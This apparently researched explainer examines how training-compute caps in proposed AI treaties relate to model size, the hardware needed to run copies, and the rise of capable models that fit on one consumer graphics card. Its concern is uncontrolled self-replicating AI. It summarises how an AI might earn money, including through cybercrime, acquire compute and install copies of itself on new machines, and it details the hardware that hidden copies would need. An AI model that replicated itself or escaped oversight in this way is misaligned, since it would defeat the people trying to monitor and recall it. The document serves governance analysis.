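# Model size, hardware requirements and the ease of running copies of AI models under a training-compute cap

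## What is a training-compute cap, and why would model size matter under one?

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Several groups concerned about catastrophic risks from AI have drafted international agreements built around such a rule. One objection to these proposals is that a cap could steer developers toward small models that run on ordinary graphics cards. Copies operating outside human control might then be cheaper to run and harder for governments to find. Whether this objection holds depends partly on how a model's size relates to the computation used to train it.

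### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Such a model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, or weights. Small models have a few billion of them and the largest have more than a trillion. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds text through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. After that the weights normally stay fixed. Running the model to produce output is called inference. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. If the model is open-weight, the developer has posted the weights for anyone to download.

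The usual unit for all this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those in use. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Inference skips that step, so each token takes about 2N operations. Training a model on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about as much compute as running it on thirty trillion.

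A cap on C limits the product of N and D but lets the developer choose the split. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a model with 8 billion parameters could train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 80 billion parameters on about 2 trillion. A model with 800 billion parameters could train on only about 200 billion tokens, far too few to make good use of its size. So a cap sets no maximum size, but the larger a model is, the less data it can train on.

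More training compute generally yields a better model. According to the law review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, prediction error falls smoothly as compute, parameters and data grow together, while practical abilities improve with occasional jumps. For example, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

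### What the draft agreements would forbid

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published the full text of a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report any planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, open their code and data to review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The inspectors would check that the run used only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

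The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, and any cluster with more capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that, by the drafters' count, had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

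MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a training run at the 10^24 FLOP cap at around a million dollars. The cap is below the training compute of two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Sixteen H100s would take 730 days to reach the cap and about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. Both times assume that the chips run at their full rated speed throughout, so real training runs would take longer.

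The drafters would have preferred to limit abilities directly. But nobody can tell what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then, MIRI argues, it may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, and inspectors can verify it by monitoring the chips. A compute cap is imprecise, though, because nobody knows how many FLOP any particular dangerous ability takes, and MIRI accepts that setting the cap at 10^24 FLOP is a gamble.

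Relying on a training-compute cap becomes riskier as training methods improve, because a given ability then takes less compute to train. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold drop each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the low figure, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22, and so escape monitoring, in a little over four years. At the high figure, this would happen in a little over one year. The draft therefore also restricts research into training methods. Its drafters expect that, without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough.

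Other proposals set much higher caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals on international AI agreements and finds training-compute caps in four of them; the other four deal with verification and don't specify one. The four with caps are the MIRI draft, the "pause button" described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's plan, detailed in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human.

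| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing, registration or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. At 10^27 FLOP, a developer could train a model with a trillion parameters on about 170 trillion tokens. At 10^24 FLOP, the developer could train a model of that size on only about 170 billion. Any push toward small models should therefore be far weaker under the two most permissive plans than under MIRI's. Besides capping training compute, Aguirre's plan limits how fast an AI system may run, to 10^20 FLOP per second.

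None of these is law. Developers may exceed the best-known threshold in force, the European Union's 10^25 FLOP, but they take on extra duties if they do. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes that figure. Its developer must then notify the authorities and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out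 that neither the Act nor the order attaches any duty to inference.

### Autonomous replication

Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few. Rules on training can therefore concentrate on large sites, whereas rules on running a dangerous model would have to cover every small cluster that could hold it. Deleting the model after training would not solve this problem, because nobody yet has a method for proving to a suspicious rival that all copies are gone.

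The problem is most serious for a model that can spread by itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), written at the testing organisation METR, calls this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can, unaided, earn money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other assets into more computing power; set itself up on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. The definition doesn't require the system to break out of the developer's servers, because someone may already have leaked or stolen the weights. Self-replication is narrower, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) treats it as one essential part of the larger ability. A cap might aim to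 prevent the full ability because, as Kinniment and colleagues argue, it is very hard to put limits on what a system might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. MIRI's draft names superintelligence as its target and treats replication as one way a trained model could become impossible to recall. Barnett adds that some systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

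### The objection and two ways of testing it

Someone who shares the aim of preventing uncontrolled copies can still doubt that a cap serves it. The argument runs in four steps.

1. A cap favours compact models, meaning models that fit in the memory of one consumer GPU, a graphics processor sold for home computers with at most about 32 GB of memory in 2026. Training compute is scarce, so developers spend it on small models and long training runs.
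2. Compact models can copy themselves. A model of that size can find a new machine, install itself there and keep itself running.
3. Copies of a compact model cost less, because a home graphics card is cheap to buy or rent and uses little electricity beside a rack of data-centre chips.
4. Copies of a compact model are harder to find, since a single card in a spare room looks like millions of others.

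If all four steps hold, a cap meant to prevent uncontrolled copies would make them cheaper to run and harder to detect. Each step needs separate evidence, because a model can be small enough to run on a home computer but very bad at setting itself up on another one.

The worry about small models is older than MIRI's draft. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argued that existing governance rests on the assumption that capable AI needs large computing infrastructure. In Kembery's view, smaller, decentralised open models would be easier to train without detection and would probably undermine that assumption. Ansari likewise lists the compression of models onto consumer hardware as a gap in rules based on training compute. In both accounts, small models can arise without a cap. The objection to a cap is that it would cause more of them, or more dangerous ones,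 and that claim needs support. If compact models would be developed anyway, a cap is responsible only for any increase it causes in their number or danger.

That difference depends on which models one compares. One comparison is between the best models available with and without a cap. If the model trained under the cap is smaller, a copy of it needs less hardware, as the objection assumes. But that model will probably also be weaker, and it may not be the best one available. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using open-weight models from before the agreement. The weights of the top ones take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, or some thirty times the memory of the largest consumer graphics card.

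The other comparison fixes a level of danger, such as the full set of skills in METR's definition, and looks at the cheapest model that reaches it with and without a cap. The cost of reaching a given level falls over time even when no government intervenes. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They argue that falling costs spread abilities even when the leading developers keep their models to themselves.

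The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose that in some future year the best capped model fits on one home graphics card but cannot maintain itself on a new machine, while developers in the uncapped world have used much larger models to train a card-sized one that can. Under the cap, the best model is then easier to hide, but only the uncapped world has a card-sized model that can replicate, so the cap has not made dangerous copies cheaper. It might do so if it led developers to put so much effort into improving small models that a card-sized replicator arrived sooner than it otherwise would have.

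## What hardware does it take to run one copy of a model?

A copy of a language model needs enough memory to hold its weights, and that memory must be fast enough to generate text at a useful speed. The model's minimum footprint is the least hardware that meets both needs. Three open-weight models from Chinese companies show the range of model sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B have 27 billion and 122 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

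### Memory

The memory a copy needs is roughly

memory ≈ weights + cache + overhead

The weights take up N × b ÷ 8 bytes, where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits used to store each one. Developers usually publish models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 GB and those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up 244 GB.

The cache holds the conversation so far. To write a new token, a model compares it with the earlier ones, and the software saves time by keeping two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token it has already processed. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this key-value cache for one conversation as

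cache (bytes) = 2 × L × h × d × n × 2

Here L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads in each layer (parallel sets of keys and values), d the count of numbers in each head, and n the number of tokens so far. The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last is for the two bytes each number takes up. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, 8 heads and 128 numbers per head, needs about 131 kB for each token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens takes about half a gigabyte, and one of 128,000 tokens takes 17 GB, slightly more than the model's weights.

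Newer designs keep the cache much smaller. *Qwen3.5 122B-A10B MoE*, the page for a compressed copy of Alibaba's larger model, lists 48 layers. Only 12 of them keep a growing cache, with two heads each, and the other 36 keep a summary of fixed size. If each head holds 256 numbers, as in the 27-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a cache of about 6 GB at the model's maximum conversation length of 262,144 tokens, which is small compared with the weights.

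Overhead is the memory taken up by the software itself and by intermediate results, and it can be considerable. In a test on hospital records, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) measured a peak of 148 GB for Llama-3.1-70B at 16 bits, when the weights alone take 140 GB. At 4 bits the peak was 54 GB, although 70 billion parameters at four bits each come to only 35 GB. A card therefore needs more memory than the size of the weight file.

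### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. A typical 4-bit method splits the weights into small groups, stores one scale for each group, and rounds every weight to one of sixteen levels on that scale. The scales also take some space. *Qwen3.6-27B for hipfire*, a compressed release of Alibaba's smaller model, uses 4.25 bits per weight, or about 14 GB. The same model is too big for any consumer GPU at 16 bits, but at 4 bits it fits on a 24 GB card with room for the cache.

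Rounding loses information, but at 8 bits this usually has little effect on accuracy. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found accuracy within 2.5% of the original in most cases. In the hospital test, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored 95% at 16 bits, 92% at 4 bits and only 65% at 8 bits. The particular 8-bit method presumably caused the drop, since the model scored well with even fewer bits.

At 4 bits, larger models lose less quality than smaller ones. *AAAC* (2026) compared four methods by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose by 1–2% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and by 6–13% for a Llama model with 1 billion.

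Predicting text is an easier test than long reasoning, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Over six reasoning benchmarks, none of four 4-bit methods lowered the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by a full point. With 100 questions or fewer per benchmark, differences that small could be chance. A 4-billion-parameter model lost 11 points with the crudest method, plain rounding, and at most 2 with more careful ones. Three-bit methods did more harm, lowering the small model's score by 5 to 27 points and the larger one's by 0 to 10.

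In the same experiments, quantised models often wrote longer chains of reasoning to reach the same answer. At 4 bits, the larger model's chains grew by 4 to 14% with every method except plain rounding, which lengthened them by 43%. At 3 bits, two methods made the small model's chains nearly four times as long. Since the user waits for the whole chain, this can cancel the gain in speed. On one benchmark, the small model took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits.

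A developer can reduce the damage by imitating the rounding during training, so that the weights adjust to it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, and the released weights are mostly at 4 bits already. Shrinking K3 further means going down to 3 or 2 bits, where losses become more likely.

### Speed for a single user

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch every weight it uses from memory. It does very little with each one before fetching the next. The time per token therefore depends mostly on how fast the memory can deliver the weights, its bandwidth:

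tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB, can read about 1.8 TB per second, so it can run a 14 GB model at up to about 125 tokens per second. The older RTX 4090, with 24 GB and about 1 TB per second, could reach at most 70. Quantisation shrinks the model file, so it can fit on a cheaper card and takes less time to read.

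The processor must also read the cache for each token, so the model slows down as a conversation grows. Llama 3 8B at 16 bits would run at about half speed after 128,000 tokens, because by then its cache is as large as its weights. Reading a prompt is much faster than writing, because the software can process all the prompt's tokens together. It uses each weight it fetches for many tokens, so arithmetic rather than bandwidth limits the speed.

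### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The other two examples are mixture-of-experts models. In these, most layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 256 experts in each such layer and uses nine of them for each token, so only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters are active at a time (the "A10B" in its name).

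The router chooses experts again for each token in each layer. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them must stay in memory, as Patel and Singh note. Memory needs therefore depend on total parameters, while the amount of arithmetic and the number of bytes read depend on active parameters. The 122-billion-parameter model needs over four times as much memory as the dense 27-billion-parameter one but does less than half the arithmetic, at about 20 billion operations per token compared with about 54 billion.

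Because only active parameters count towards training compute, one of two models trained right up to the same cap can need several times as much memory as the other.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters for the model. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026), an article published before the weights came out, estimated 50 billion active. The router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, or under 2%, but two other experts and the rest of each layer run for every token, so almost 4% of the parameters are active.

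Mixture-of-experts models usually run well below the speed that memory bandwidth would allow. *Qwen3.5 122B A10B*, a guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports 127 tokens per second for one user on an AMD MI325X accelerator at 8 bits. That chip reads about 6 TB per second and the active weights take up about 10 GB, so bandwidth would allow about 600 tokens per second. A newer AMD chip reached 143 tokens per second, against a limit of 800. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) also found that the bytes of weights read do not fully explain how long a GPU takes to serve one user. The estimate was furthest off for a model with many small experts.

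Speculative decoding, a common technique, partly gets around the limit. A small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second for a single user on sixteen Nvidia GB300 chips without speculative decoding, and 370 with it.

### The three examples compared

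The table gives the memory for the weights alone, leaving out the cache, the overhead and the scales that quantisation adds.

| Model | Weight file | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Minimum hardware | Speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB (16-bit) | 54 GB | 14 GB | one 24 GB consumer GPU, at 4 bits | at most 125 tokens/s on an RTX 5090 (calculated) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | about 120 GB (8-bit) | 244 GB | 61 GB | one 80 GB data-centre GPU, at 4 bits | 127–143 tokens/s on one AMD accelerator at 8 bits (measured) |
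| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB (mostly 4-bit) | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | eight Nvidia B300s | 118 tokens/s on sixteen GB300s (measured) |

People often use more hardware than the minimum. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B on an 80 GB A100, an older data-centre chip that can hold the model without quantisation. They ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100s, whose combined 160 GB is enough for an 8-bit copy but not a 16-bit one. The vLLM project recommends four H100s for the 8-bit version and eight for the 16-bit.

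The middle model is too large for any single consumer graphics card, but it can also run without a data-centre chip. Nvidia sells a small desktop computer, the DGX Spark, with 128 GB of memory shared between its processor and graphics chip, and *Qwen3.5 122B-A10B MoE* is a 4-bit copy for that machine. The Spark reads its memory at only about 273 GB per second, which limits the model to around 50 tokens per second.

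Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3 in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), because large groups of closely linked chips serve many users more cheaply. But the model can run on far fewer. According to vLLM, it barely fits on one server with eight B300s, and it needs at least sixteen of the previous chip, the B200.

Older hardware can also run K3. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s the day after the weights came out, although the official guides did not list that chip (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). The H100s were in four servers connected by ordinary Ethernet rather than the special high-speed links that large clusters normally have. Hyperstack needed 32 chips because 16 had too little memory and the model's layers divide evenly only among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The weights took up nearly 60 GB on each chip, compared with the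 roughly 45 GB expected from an even split of the file.

### How firm is the memory limit?

The weights can sit in the computer's ordinary system memory, or even on its disk, while the graphics card handles only the parts that every token uses. Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement well, because the machine needs to read only a small share of the weights for each token. It is slower than keeping all the weights in the card's own memory, because an ordinary desktop reads its system memory at about 90 GB per second, around a twentieth of the speed at which an RTX 5090 reads its own.

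Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, has a 600 GB weight file. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* describes how a hobbyist ran it on a workstation with one RTX 3060, a modest gaming card with 12 GB of memory. The weights were stored in 768 GB of second-hand Optane, a discontinued Intel memory that is slower than normal memory but faster than a disk. The workstation used 192 GB of normal memory as a cache and kept the routing components on the card. It generated about four tokens per second.

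*Kimi K2.5*, a guide from the model-compression company Unsloth, offers a 240 GB version of the model that uses about 1.8 bits per weight. Unsloth expects it to run at around ten tokens per second on one 24 GB graphics card with about 256 GB of system memory. This much compression may well make the model worse than the original.

The evidence for K3 itself is more limited. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* relays one user's report of running a roughly 2-bit version on a machine with 768 GB of system memory and two RTX 5090s. The standard speed test crashed on that machine.

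Disks are even slower. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 134 GB file at 4 bits, on a computer that streamed the experts from a solid-state disk. Each token required reading about 12 GB, and the disk delivered 2.4 GB per second, so the bandwidth formula predicts 0.2 tokens per second. The computer generated 0.13 tokens per second from a cold start and 0.44 after warming up, presumably because some of the weights were in system memory by then.

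Whether such speeds are useful depends on the task. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model wrote about 18,600 tokens on average to solve one problem from a mathematics competition. Writing that many tokens takes two and a half minutes at 125 tokens per second, over an hour at four, and nearly twelve hours at 0.44. Long prompts would slow a copy down too. The K3 home machine read its input at 50 to 70 tokens per second, so it would need about half an hour to read 100,000 tokens of code or documents. A copy that has all night to write a few emails could tolerate such delays, but they would be too long for one that has to react to a defender.

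A very large model can therefore run on a machine with a single home graphics card if the machine has enough system memory. Few home computers have hundreds of gigabytes of memory, though, and the machines that do are workstations or servers. A compact model like Qwen3.6-27B needs far less memory, and at 4 bits it runs at full speed on hardware that many people already own.

### Batching

A chip serving one user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Each second, an H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations and read about 3.35 trillion bytes, or roughly 300 operations per byte. Writing one token takes two operations for each two-byte weight, or one operation per byte. With a single user, the chip therefore uses about 1/300 of its arithmetic capacity.

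The remedy is batching, which means generating text for many users at once. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can apply that weight to the next token of every conversation under way. Generating one token for each of ten conversations takes only slightly longer than generating one token for a single conversation, so total output rises almost tenfold. Adding conversations keeps raising output until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck or the memory fills up with the separate cache that each conversation needs.

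The gain comes more slowly with mixture-of-experts models because different conversations use different experts. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives the average number of tokens each expert handles at a time as B × K ÷ E, where B is the number of conversations, K the number of experts the router picks and E the total number of experts. K3 needs 56 conversations to average one token per expert.

Real installations reach roughly these numbers. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists settings for up to 56 simultaneous requests on sixteen GB200s. Hyperstack's 32 H100s accepted up to 49, but the cache had room for only about 140,000 tokens in total, or under 3,000 per request with all 49 running. vLLM's guide allows up to 64 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on a single AMD accelerator.

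Batching helps much less on a machine that is short of memory. *Cacheable by Design?* reports that on the computer with the solid-state disk, total output rose with up to eight simultaneous conversations. With 32, the machine spent its time moving weights in and out of memory, and output fell to 0.09 tokens per second.

Running a thousand instances therefore doesn't take a thousand times the hardware of one. A single instance of K3 needs at least eight data-centre chips to run at full speed. With those vLLM settings, a thousand instances would need about eighteen sixteen-chip installations, or less than a third of a chip per instance. A compact model can be batched too, because a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B leaves about 18 GB free on an RTX 5090 for the caches of several conversations. The compact model still needs less hardware per instance, but the gap is much narrower than it is between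 single copies.

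## How much capability fits on one consumer graphics card?

The largest consumer cards can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. Card memory has grown slowly, but the models that fit in it have improved very fast. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), the research group Epoch AI measured how many months these models trail the best models of any size.

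### The lag behind the best models

Epoch calculated the largest model that fits on one card, allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and about 2 GB for overhead. This gave a limit of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time. Epoch then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best open-weight models under the limit and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and calculated the average distance between the lines in months.

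| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite of several tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which is small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card, scored 74%.

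Epoch puts the overall lag at 6 to 12 months. The three shorter figures are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. The longest lag comes from the only measure that relies on users' own judgement. Epoch also warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* supports that warning. It compares open models of every size with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private tests, which developers can't easily train for. Part of the difference may arise because private testers use hosting services, some of which run open models badly. If small models show the same pattern, Epoch's seven months would become about a year.

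The size limit assumes short conversations. Epoch notes that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to about 16 GB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, though newer model designs with smaller caches can leave room for more.

### The best card-sized models of late 2026

Epoch has not repeated this comparison, but newer scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis suggest a similar lag in early 2026. In April, its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 set to medium reasoning, and that Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 set to low reasoning. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier.

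Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 (medium) by 55 to 46 on tasks that require a model to work through many steps with tools, but it did worse, −42 to −10, on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers.

Alibaba released its next 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8 27B, in August 2026, and it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this equalled the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It was one point below the scores of two much larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion).

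Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests. Version 4.1 of the index, described in *Tendencias de IA*, included GPQA Diamond and a scientific coding test. Version 5.0.2 has neither, and adds harder tests of office work, software development and scientific work at a computer terminal. On this version, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models*. GLM-5.3 scores 32, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scores 47. Some of the new gap reflects progress by the larger models, since GLM-5.3 is newer than the version that Qwen nearly equalled in August. But the models probably seemed close in large part because the earlier tests were too easy to show the differences between them.

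Qwen3.8 27B also gets half its score from long reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives it 10 points with reasoning off. At the highest reasoning setting, it takes 29 minutes per task on hosted hardware, running at 64 tokens per second. A home card could generate text about that fast, but the long reasoning would take up cache memory.

On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It scores 25 on the new index, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). That is five points above Qwen3.8 27B, three below OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and the highest of any model with under 150 billion parameters. It has less of a lead in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, which ranks small models on a scale that combines all the company's tests. Qwen4-35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini both score 300,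 Nanbeige4.3-33B scores 299 and Gemma 4 31B scores 253.

How much graphics memory the new Qwen model needs depends on whether its embeddings are kept on the card. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, reports about 20.5 billion embedding parameters on top of the 35 billion in the name. At 4 bits per parameter, all of these would take about 28 GB and nearly fill an RTX 5090. 智东西's headline gives a requirement of 18 GB, which is about what the main 35 billion parameters take. The embeddings can presumably stay in ordinary system memory, because they are a lookup table from which each token needs only a few entries.

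### How fast the required size falls

One can also fix a score and ask how large a model must be to reach it. Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, did this in *Small models, big threats*, using results for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of instruction-following, mathematics, science and reasoning, then found the 25th-percentile size of the models above a given score at each date. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

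Puri's abstract describes this as a fall of "more than 10X" for competitive scores, which overstates the result. A score of 35% was not competitive, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The data are also old for a 2026 paper. According to Epoch, the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the year studied probably ended around then.

The method may also exaggerate the trend. Anyone could submit a modified version of an existing model, so once one small model passed 35%, its many variants would lower the 25th-percentile size even if nobody had trained a better small model. Puri found similar trends on each of the six tests separately, so no single test explains the result. But developers may have tuned their models to all six, and Puri acknowledges that high benchmark scores do not necessarily make a model useful.

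Puri also estimated the computation needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, and found that consumer-grade hardware could handle nearly all of them. The estimate assumes that models with under 30 billion parameters are good enough for the work, which Puri says is not fully proven. Writing thousands of fake posts is also much easier than keeping a copy of a model running on a stranger's machine.

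*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) offers a more formal measure, called capability density:

density = N_eff ÷ N

A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well (N_eff), divided by the model's actual number of parameters (N). A model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2. The highest density among 29 open base models doubled about every 3.3 months, according to the summary in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). At that rate, it rises about twelvefold each year.

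This closely matches Puri's figure of a tenfold fall in model size, but both results rely on public benchmarks from roughly the same period. *Densing Law of LLMs* measures only relative density because current benchmarks cannot determine a model's absolute ability.

The trend does not extend to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Models of a fixed size gained less than 2 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have gained about 15 points a year if the density of facts had doubled every 3.5 months. A small model therefore still stores far fewer facts than a large one, although a copy with an internet connection could look up many of those it lacks.

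*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, holds memory constant instead. It tracks the best open-weight model that runs at at least five tokens per second on the top MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, the best score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The model that scored 47 takes up 81 GB, but Qwen3.6-27B scored 46 and takes up only 15 GB, so nearly all of the gain was available on a single consumer card.

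The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but that doubling time has no clear meaning because a score of 20 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 10. Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from January 2026, scored 47 on the same index. The index probably misses some of what the larger model does better, because otherwise the size needed for roughly the same ability would have fallen 37-fold in three months.

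### Which gains would continue under a cap?

Several different things have made card-sized models better, and a training-compute cap would affect them differently.

Training methods would keep improving under a cap that limits only compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of such improvements on the cost of running models. It found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. For open models alone, and after adjusting for falling hardware prices, the decline was about threefold a year, which the paper attributes to more efficient algorithms.

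Some of the improvement comes from training small models for longer, which a strict cap would limit. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch reports that the amount of training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed training budget. The usual estimate of that ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. Training a dense model with 27 billion parameters at 20 times that ratio would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over MIRI's cap but far below the two caps of 10^27.

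Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one, would continue with existing strong models, but a cap would prevent developers from training new ones above it.

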